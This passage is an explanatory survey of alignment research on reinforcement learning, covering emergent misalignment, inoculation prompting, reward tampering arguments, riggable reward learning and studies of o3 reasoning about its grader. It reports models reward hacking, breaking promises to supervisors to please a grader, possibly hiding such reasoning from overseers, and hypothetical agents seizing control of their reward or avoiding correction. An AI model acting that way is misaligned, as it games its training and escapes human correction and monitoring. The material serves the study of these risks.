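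The post is mainly about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as coding. This training involves both action exploration, which concerns what the model does, and motivation exploration, which concerns why it does it and how it sees its own role. Riché and colleagues use "motivations" to mean features of the model's internal computation, not felt desires. These features describe the character producing the text more than the situation, stay partly the same from task to task, and affect how the model behaves in new tasks.

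### Why reward can't choose between motives

Suppose a coding model has two motives, "help the user" and "pass the tests". The first is active in a share p of its attempts and the second in the rest. If attempts with these motives earn average rewards R₁ and R₂, the simplest policy-gradient training changes the log-odds of "help the user" at an average rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

When both motives lead to the same code, R₁ equals R₂ and the rate is zero. Apart from chance, the model finishes training with the mix of motives it started with. It has also practised writing good code with whichever motive was active. Riché and colleagues cite a hypothesis called entangled generalization, which holds that rewarding an answer strengthens both the answer and the features that were active while the model produced it. If so, a developer who wants a helpful model should make sure the helpful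 motive is active when the model is rewarded.

The other proposals widen the range of goals and use feedback to eliminate the wrong ones. Hubinger's objective exploration, for example, would have a model visit both the arrow and the exit. This approach narrows the range, because trying a second motive yields no information and may strengthen that motive. The developer has to know beforehand which motive is right and have some way to influence which one is active.

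But reward can favour one motive over another. Suppose an honest solution passes the tests 40% of the time, while exploiting a flaw in the tests always passes. A model trying to help exploits the flaw in 10% of attempts, and a model trying to pass the tests does so in 60%. Their average rewards are 0.46 and 0.76, so training favours trying to pass the tests. If the developers say that exploiting the flaw is fine in this exercise, a helpful model may do it just as often. If it does, both models average 0.76, and training no longer favours either motive.

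A commenter asked Riché and colleagues how working on motives could help against deceptive alignment, since a deceptive model also earns high rewards. They replied that blocking a rewarded action creates pressure to find a way around the block, such as deception. Changing the motive while leaving the reward within reach creates less of that pressure, which is the advantage they see in this approach.

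Riché and colleagues suggest that, when exploring motives, developers could use prompts, discard attempts that show unwanted motives, or adjust the model's internal activity along directions associated with its character. Developers could also give the model a way to report tasks that reward bad behaviour. They already have commercial reasons to improve action exploration, but a model that finds good actions for bad reasons may be just as useful commercially. Riché and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model might steer its own exploration to influence its training.

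### The same code for a different reason

Part of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and other researchers discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on responses that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user about it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that one of these models, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

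The original experiment included a second dataset with the same insecure code, but here the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned. Since the answers were identical, the difference must have come from the requests. Riché and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's view of its own role during training affects how it generalizes.

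A month after that post, Dubiński and colleagues reported a retest that weakens this support. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When they added a line about preparing materials for a class, the rate of misaligned answers rose to an average of 7.1% across seven training runs. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the line. GPT-4o, trained on the same educational examples, reached only 0.3% with the added line, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

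The comparison between the two datasets isolates the effect of the stated reason for the code unusually well. But it doesn't involve exploration, because the model learned from prewritten answers and never tried out a motive of its own. The experimenters also inferred the model's motive from its later behaviour instead of measuring it, and the retest shows that this behaviour can look fine until someone mentions a class.

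### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

Inoculation prompting turns the educational framing into a general method. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model with an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then test it without that instruction. In their simplest example, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

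Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising. The model would already answer in Spanish when told to, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it answers in general.

They applied the same idea to emergent misalignment by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples. When tested without this instruction, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers, though it still wrote insecure code. The same instruction worked for a dataset of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. It also worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had caused some misalignment too.

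The meaning of the instruction matters. One effective version told the model that its code often contained subtle errors, while a placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not help. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it further on German answers. When this further training used a neutral instruction, Bob began speaking German too, but when it used the instruction "You are Alice", Bob kept speaking Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, so that the name Alice had no connection with German, the instruction no longer kept Bob from speaking German.

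These results fit the argument about motives, but one side experiment fits it poorly. A model trained on lists of numbers from an owl-loving model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. The instruction "You hate owls" prevented this increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. If the instruction worked by supplying a motive for the data, love of birds should have explained the data better than hatred of owls. Tan and colleagues suspect that training had made the word "owl" more prominent, in which case any instruction mentioning owls would have prevented the increase.

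Developers can at least screen instructions before they train. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remains afterwards. In the emergent-misalignment tests of *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser, worked better.

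### What the instruction leaves behind

If inoculation gave the model a harmless motive, its effects should stay harmless when the instruction returns. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a narrow instruction, which told the model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. They trained models on wrong trivia answers under this instruction, then asked the eight open-ended questions. These were not trivia, so the models should have answered them well.

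With the instruction back in place, many of the answers were misaligned. In the table, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a longer instruction to the same effect.

| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
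| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same, with the reasoning kept | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers brings the experiment closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. This roughly halved the problem, and removed it under instructions that resembled the original. In a replication with two other models, the same training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a lot but not Qwen3-32B.

The reasoning result seems to support the case for motives most directly, since the reasoning can state a harmless motive, such as the user wanting a wrong answer as part of a game. Keeping the reasoning in the data cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the larger drop, from 18.4% to 6.3%, occurred without it. The examples without reasoning still had empty markers where it had been, and their answers came from a model that had reasoned first. The format or the answers may therefore explain most of the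 improvement.

The behavior can return even when a prompt doesn't repeat the training instruction word for word. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The trained model gave misaligned answers when told, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model. Another dataset contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, a model trained on it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs, but repeating the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, had some effect. With a differently worded inoculation, the persona came back only under prompts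 very similar to that inoculation.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They propose that training changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and that inoculation mainly reduces the general change. The cues that bring the behaviour back are hard to guess from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the original instruction produced. The similarity of these states predicted a cue's strength better than the similarity of the two texts did.

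Testers could use a prompt with such a cue to tell motives apart, but they are unlikely to think of the right cue if they don't know what was in the training data.

### When the model makes its own attempts

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on finished answers, so they provide little evidence about exploration. The closest test of the proposal is a 2025 study at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Riché and colleagues, models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own training environments became misaligned on a range of other tests. Telling the models during reinforcement learning that such hacking was acceptable changed how they generalized without changing their behaviour in the training environments. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment by 75–90% and that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

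The models in this study produced their own attempts and reasoning with the instruction present throughout. Anthropic also tried adding a permissive instruction to finished attempts and fine-tuning on the result, but this did not prevent the misalignment, especially on agentic tasks. The difference suggests that the instruction has to be present while the model is trying things out, as we would expect if the argument about motivation exploration is right. But the two versions also used different training methods, which could explain the difference instead.

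The tests in the Anthropic study ran without the training instruction. Given what happened when Dubiński and colleagues restored theirs, the 75–90% figure may not hold in contexts that resemble training. The study also found that the effect of a different treatment, ordinary safety training on conversations, depended on context. After this training, the reward-hacking models behaved well in conversation, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some agent tasks.

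In a 2025 experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, training a model on correct outcomes still increased reward hacking. Riché and colleagues attribute this to the model's reasoning, which contained thoughts about exploiting the task. Tan and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing that hacking increased when the experimenters removed explanatory context from the data. In either case, rewarding wrong outcomes can't have been the cause, but it is less clear that a motive was. A model that learns to write about exploits may simply become more likely to think of one the next time, whatever it is trying to achieve.

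Riché and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive rather than decisive", because no experiment separates the exploration of motives from the exploration of actions. An instruction that permits hacking changes how a model interprets the hack, but it may also change how often the model tries it. A cleaner experiment would compare two training runs that differ only in the model's motives, with the model trying the same actions equally often and earning the same rewards in both.

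### Doubts about motives

Even that experiment would need a way to tell what the model's reasons are. Training a model to say that it has good intentions might change only what it says. Riché and colleagues worry that strong optimization could teach a model to rationalize, much as people do, describing its motives as good while something else determines its behaviour. They acknowledge that "motives" may be only an interpretation that people place on patterns of action. They think the evidence points to something real beyond the visible behaviour, but call for experiments on how much a model's view of itself matters.

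Their argument assumes that a model's behaviour comes from a character, or persona, that it learned from human writing. One commenter doubted that the persona would survive a very long period of reinforcement learning, and offered the hypothetical example of a network that starts with random weights and learns everything from reward. There is little reason to expect such a network to develop anything like a persona. The commenter thought developers would still try to preserve personas, because they are easy to reason about and make for good products.

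Another commenter disputed the premise that reward can't distinguish between motives. Developers could reward a good outcome only when principled reasoning led to it, or score the whole chain of reasoning against a written set of values. In the earlier formula, this would make R₁ larger than R₂ even when the code is identical. Others replied that a model could learn to produce reasoning that only looks benevolent. If training penalizes bad thoughts, a model may learn to hide them, and developers lose their best means of noticing a problem. One commenter preferred to use the reasoning only to detect reward hacking. Developers would then fix the faulty task and restart training from a point before the hacking began.

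That commenter would also remove the need for special motives as far as possible, by making sure that no task rewards cheating and that a helpful assistant would have good reason to work hard on every task. Riché and colleagues agree that it is best to avoid faulty tasks, but expect developers to miss some. They also think models may come to seek power even in harmless environments, because power is useful for many goals, and that some developers may deliberately train models to seek it.

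A more technical suggestion was to split each training update in two, putting changes related to the model's character into a separate add-on and all other changes into the model itself. Developers could watch the add-on for sudden growth, trace that growth to particular tasks, and discard the add-on after training. The commenter argued that this gives the model no incentive to hide anything, because it doesn't block what the model would learn. The suggestion, offered as an idea to try, depends on finding the parts of the network that encode character.

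### Updating desires too much or too little

Keeping a model's motives fixed while its skills improve has a more general drawback, which Steven Byrnes describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He imagines a future AI that learns in two ways, as people do. One changes beliefs, as when a person finds out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other changes desires, as when a person enjoys a new activity. In the AI, the second kind of learning adjusts its desires to fit its reward function better and better.

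Byrnes argues that any reward function will contain mistakes, so an AI whose desires fit it too well will exploit them. If human approval counts as reward, for example, the AI may force people to approve. Stopping the updates to its desires avoids this, but leaves the AI with whatever desires it had at that point, which may depend on the order of its training or on chance. Byrnes considers it a bigger problem that desires rest on vague concepts such as "human flourishing", which the AI will have to apply to situations nobody foresaw. A person in such a situation can consult their moral feelings again, but an AI whose desires no longer respond to reward has no comparable source of correction.

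He calls this a choice of poisons. In his terms, updating desires too little causes goal misgeneralization, and updating them too much causes the AI to exploit the reward function. A commenter pointed out that an AI can have both problems at once, so a point halfway between them is not necessarily safe.

The proposal to shape motives leans towards too little updating. It protects good motives from mistakes in the reward, but it also protects bad motives from correction. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the motives the model has when reinforcement learning begins. Riché and colleagues think that current models have reasonably good values at that stage. Byrnes also thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate people, but he expects reinforcement learning to matter more over time. He doubts that an AI generally learns good desires first. It might learn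 "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people's annoyance follows directly from the AI getting caught.

Stopping all updates at a set time would not help in that case, since the desire would be wrong from the first update. Byrnes is more interested in stopping updates selectively, and thinks human compassion may work this way. People learn it from others who are physically present, and they don't unlearn it when they think about people who are far away and can't react. Equivalent training would let feedback change a model's motives only in tasks where the feedback is trustworthy.

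The discussion of the March post includes a scheme along these lines. Developers would label the competitive or exploitable tasks as skills training and teach the model in advance that ruthless behaviour there is not part of its character. Outside the labelled tasks, they would continue ordinary assistant training and add some carefully secured tasks, so that the skills learned in the labelled tasks carry over without the values. A commenter warned that transferring only the skills would take thought and experiment.

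*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related kind of label. At an earlier stage of training, the model learned a made-up word that marks an environment as quarantined. Every prompt that used the word at test time increased misalignment. Prompts that replaced the word with ordinary synonyms, or said that the model was not in such an environment, often did too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

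## When the agent tests what its reward measures

Moving the coin corrects a CoinRun agent because the reward still depends on the coin. But the agent's reward is only a number that a program computes, and "make the number high" fits its experience as well as "get the coin" does. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice both possible goals, test them and settle on making the number high.

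### Two readings of the same reward

Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen. A person inspects the kitchen and shows a score between 0 and 1 on a screen. A camera reads the score and sends it to the robot as its reward. The robot earns reward for the state of the kitchen under what the paper calls the distal model, and for the number the camera sends under the proximal model. The camera has always read the screen correctly, so both models fit everything the robot has experienced.

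The robot can test which model is right by leaving the kitchen dirty and holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0 and the proximal model predicts 1. The robot receives 1, which favours the proximal model, just as moving the coin favoured "get the coin". If the camera makes no errors, one test is enough to eliminate the distal model. The robot's best plan is then to keep the card in place.

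This is objective exploration much as Hubinger described it, since the robot is finding out which goal its reward stands for. The intended goal was among the candidates, and the robot could easily reach a situation that distinguished that goal from the proxy. But the test itself made the feedback in that situation wrong. Because the robot has only the number to go by, it has no reason to throw out the score from the card, as a designer would.

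Training on more situations would not fix this. A designer can train against "go right" by finding levels where that goal loses reward. No such levels exist for "make the number high", because the reward is the number. Wherever this goal conflicts with the intended one, an agent that pursues the high number earns more than an agent that pursues the intended goal.

Whether the robot tries the card depends on how likely it thinks the proximal model is and how far ahead it plans. Suppose cleaning earns 0.8 per step, and trying the card takes one step, during which the robot can't clean. Trying the card loses the robot 0.8 if the distal model is right, but gains it 0.2 in that step and every later one if the proximal model is right. The test is worthwhile for a robot that plans N steps ahead when the probability it gives the proximal model is above 4/(4 + N).

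| Steps the robot plans for | Probability of the proximal model above which it tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

In the maze with the arrow and the exit, an agent that was 95% sure of its target had no reason to test. But here, a robot that plans for 1,000 steps would test even if it were 99% sure that its reward depended on the kitchen.

Interventions like the card are called reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an "implemented reward function", which is the program or other object that turns information about the world into the number the agent receives. An agent can falsify that information, as with the card, or change the program or its output. Experimenters once did something like this second kind of tampering to rats, using electrodes to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre directly.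 When developers train the reward function on human feedback, an agent can also change the function by influencing the feedback. Cohen and colleagues extend their argument to assistance games because the assistant can similarly interfere with what it observes the human do.

An agent with the proximal goal would benefit from making the number even slightly more secure, including against people who might take the card away. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

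### The six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions, and each would fail for some kinds of agent.

| Assumption | An agent for which it would fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | One that never considers where its reward comes from |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them | One trained to stay close to what people would do |
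| 3. It has no large bias towards the distal model | One that has only ever seen chess boards |
| 4. Testing costs little, whichever model is right | One that plans only a few steps ahead |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | One sealed in a box with its operator |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that can be won | One not much more capable than people |

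Cohen defends the first assumption with the example of an agent that gets 50 tries at each of many unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must work out what produces the score in each game. Critics accept that a capable agent could do this, but deny that it would then adopt the score as its goal. One compared such an agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because they would change what he wants. The first assumption is therefore plausible for capable agents, but the argument also depends on the agent defining its goal by its reward.

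The second assumption would fail if developers kept an agent close to imitating people, since few people would hold a card in front of the camera. Developers already train some systems this way for ordinary reasons. Cohen expects the technique to become much less useful once reinforcement learning generally exceeds human performance, because imitation would then hold the agent back. He has also designed a "pessimistic" agent that does not satisfy the assumption, so such advanced agents are at least possible in theory.

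Whether the third assumption holds depends on what the agent has seen. For an agent that knows only chess, "reward comes from winning" is a short explanation. The proximal alternative has to describe a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and the memory cell where it records the result. If an agent halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, 20 extra bits put the proximal model at odds of about one to a million. The robot in the kitchen would then have to plan more than four million steps ahead for the test to be worthwhile. But a robot that works in the world already needs a model containing cameras and screens, so the proximal model might take only five extra bits. Its odds would then be 1 to 32, and planning 129 steps ahead would be enough.

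Cohen concedes that chess-like cases exist. But he expects useful agents to work in the real world and to start from models of it that other developers have already trained. This seems right for language models, which learn a lot about computers and scoring before reinforcement learning begins.

Developers have the most control over the fourth assumption. In the table of planning horizons, a robot that looks two steps ahead tests only if it thinks the proximal model is more likely than not. A robot that has stopped learning cannot use a test. Shortening the horizon or stopping learning makes the agent less useful, and Cohen doubts that many developers would accept either restriction without a specific reason. Operators could also try to block every test that would lose the agent little reward, but they would have to anticipate all of them.

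The last two assumptions concern whether the agent could gain lasting control of its reward. Cohen proposed a way around the fifth, which is to keep the operator and the agent's computer in a sealed room for the whole episode, with tripwires that end the episode if anything threatens the seal. The agent maximizes only the reward within the episode, so influence outside the room would not help it. He thinks such a room is feasible, but does not expect developers to build one unless they are trying to prevent this problem. The sixth assumption is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced", so it mainly limits which agents the conclusion applies to.

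### Agents that never press the button

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not naturally produce agents that pursue reward. He considers algorithms such as PPO, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot was recognising and picking up rubbish at the time, so training strengthens those habits. It was probably not thinking about the button, so training does not strengthen a goal of pressing it.

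A common counterargument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward for reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training that selects for getting reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

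Theorems show that some algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Incomplete exploration can therefore leave an agent with a goal other than reward. For example, a robot that accidentally presses its own button in one episode out of a million has a 90% chance of never pressing it in 100,000 episodes. If it never does, training cannot reinforce pressing it.

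Cohen's agent plans the test instead of waiting for an accident. Turner's answer is that a robot that wants rubbish in bins could predict that pressing the button would make it want to press it again. It would then put less rubbish in bins, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

In a discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that an agent may deliberately avoid situations where reward and its current goal diverge, much as a person avoids addictive drugs. The commenter welcomed this because it protects the agent from learning to pursue reward. But it would also protect a goal that only roughly matches what the designers wanted, because the agent would avoid the situations in which feedback could correct it. If a CoinRun agent that had learned to go right behaved this way, it would avoid levels where the coin isn't on the right.

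Another commenter thought incomplete exploration would rarely be enough to protect the agent. If reward differs from the task only when the agent seizes control of the reward, the agent can avoid doing that. But human ratings differ slightly from the intended goal almost everywhere, so a model can nearly always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like. Training would never reinforce the task alone. The reply was that small differences in reward don't always determine what a model learns, since other features of the training algorithm can favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

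The choice of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's claim, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. Turner's own essay describes one, value iteration. It keeps a table of the estimated value of every state and passes a high reward back, step by step, to every state from which the agent could reach it. If tampering is in the table and earns the most, value iteration will find it. A planner with an accurate model of its own reward has much in common with this method, more than a policy trained by PPO does.

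Cohen and Turner are therefore partly describing different kinds of agent. Cohen's argument is strong for an agent that plans far ahead to maximize reward and keeps revising its model of where reward comes from, but it does not show that ordinary training produces such an agent. Turner has since said that he finds reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models know about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that would reliably skip the task to get reward if doing the task earned none. In support, he cites an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in well under 1% of trials.

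### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent can also corrupt its feedback without touching a sensor, by choosing its source. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its running example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt the first recommendation it gets from a parent. The child would get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function, because success as a banker is easier.

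A history h is everything the agent has done and observed. A learning process gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after each complete history. The process is unriggable if, at every point along the way, the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise the process is riggable, and the agent can steer what it "learns".

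A stronger property is that the agent's actions cannot affect the right answer at all. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment μ fixes the probability of each reward function and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments. Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what it believes about its parents.

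| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | If it asks its father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both will give the same answer, and either is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is equally likely, whatever the other parent says | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

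If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. If they are certain to disagree, the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, where they might disagree, the child's question still partly creates the answer, even though the odds are even whichever parent it asks. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The mother's answer would be a discovery only if banker were the right career in that world, and the father's only if doctor were. Both can't be true, so at least one of the answers would not be a discovery.

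Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a win by white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and throws the game.

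Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The paper's first main theorem is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, possibly on a larger set of environments, that has the same expected reward function after every history and so leads to the same best behaviour. The two processes match only on average, and the uninfluenceable one can involve odd reward functions. For the child in the middle row, one of these functions is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function.

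A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. An agent that acts optimally may do this if its learning process is riggable, but never if the process is unriggable. Suppose a child's mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking her is worse under both reward functions, but the child ends up with a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 if it asks her and 1 if it asks the father, so it asks her.

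By the second theorem, a process is riggable exactly when some consistent relabelling of its reward functions would lead the optimal agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. One such relabelling subtracts 1 from both of the child's reward functions whenever the child asks its mother.

### What fixing the goal in advance costs

The proposed fix bases the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy. In the paper's illustration, a designer tells an agent to maximize whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If the designer instead tells it to maximize what would have been written if nobody had switched it on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

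The construction works for any learning process. For each possible environment, the designer works out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions the agent would learn from them. These probabilities depend only on the environment, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tried this on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, was one square from the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, was on the opposite side. The father was one square away and the mother two, and each turn reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the true reward function was whichever one she would name. An agent that asked neither parent counted each career as 50% likely. In the table, the standard agent's own estimate is the reward it expected to earn.

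| The agent's belief | Standard agent | Its own estimate | True reward | Repaired agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
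| Both will agree, either way | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most troubling for any scheme that relies on an agent seeking feedback. The agent knows exactly what its parents would say, but it avoids asking because the answer would replace a goal worth an average of 5 with one worth at most 1. Shah's argument that an uncertain agent will seek information about its goal holds when the answer reveals the goal, but when the answer changes the goal, the information can have negative value to the agent even though it is correct and asking carries no penalty.

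The repaired agent goes straight to the right square in the first two rows because it already knows what its mother would say. But the designer had to decide beforehand that the mother's answer counts. If the default policy had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted instead. Someone also has to define "asking" and "parent" so precisely that the agent can't satisfy the definition in some unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem open.

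The largest drawback is that people can no longer change their minds about the agent's goal. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with exploration corrigibility, which relies on designers correcting the agent as it learns. An uninfluenceable process would respond to their later corrections only if its original definition had provided for them. If the family realised halfway through that the child should become a teacher, the repaired agent would still head for the money or the stethoscope. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

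The repair would remove the robot's reason to hold up the card if the robot's goal were to earn the score that would have appeared without the card. But the theorems assume that the agent already has the learning process its designer chose and knows how its observations relate to its reward function. Cohen's agent has to infer both from the rewards it receives. For that agent, "the score that would have appeared" is one more hypothesis, and the result of holding up the card would be evidence against it too.

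### Models that look for the grader

Reinforcement learning for language models often relies on a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. There is now good evidence that some models reason about the grader. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the training of o3, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. Metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and skill during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed.

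Metagaming rose even in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. Newer training runs showed a similar rise, not only o3. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, with confirmed cases in about 0.03% of the assistant turns sampled from ChatGPT.

A model that mentions a grader may still be pursuing the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. They further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

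This creates a distinguishing environment by changing the model's beliefs instead of the level. A model that follows its developers' wishes should keep the promise in the first copy, and one that follows the grader should break it. The documents were necessary because a model might not believe such a claim in a prompt, or might recognise a test and answer as it thought the testers wanted.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
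|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' sensitivity stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to all documents. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

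These were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so the figures do not describe a released product. They also don't show why the models followed the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) found that reading the model's reasoning doesn't establish its motive either. In almost any interaction, the model speculated at length about the environment's real purpose, with so many layers of guessing about what the testers wanted it to think that its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

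The results make Cohen's first assumption hard to reject for current language models, since these models do form hypotheses about where their scores come from. In one example from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, a version of o3 from late in training faced an impossible coding task. It reasoned about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch how it had got around the requirements. But finding out what a grader rewards and then doing it is different from altering the score. Turner would count most of the cheating seen so far as finding unintended solutions to a task. Putting the card in front of the camera does alter the score, and the experiments with o3 did not test whether a model would take that further step.

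Ordinary training may not remove the habit, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a full score. If developers catch it misbehaving and train against that, it may learn only that this grader is stricter than it had thought. After o3's later training, metagaming on the impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

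## When a test cannot be undone

The robot can take its card away from the camera, and a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin simply starts the next level. Other tests have permanent effects. A self-driving car, for example, can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A state the agent cannot recover from is called a trap.

### Why most guarantees leave out traps

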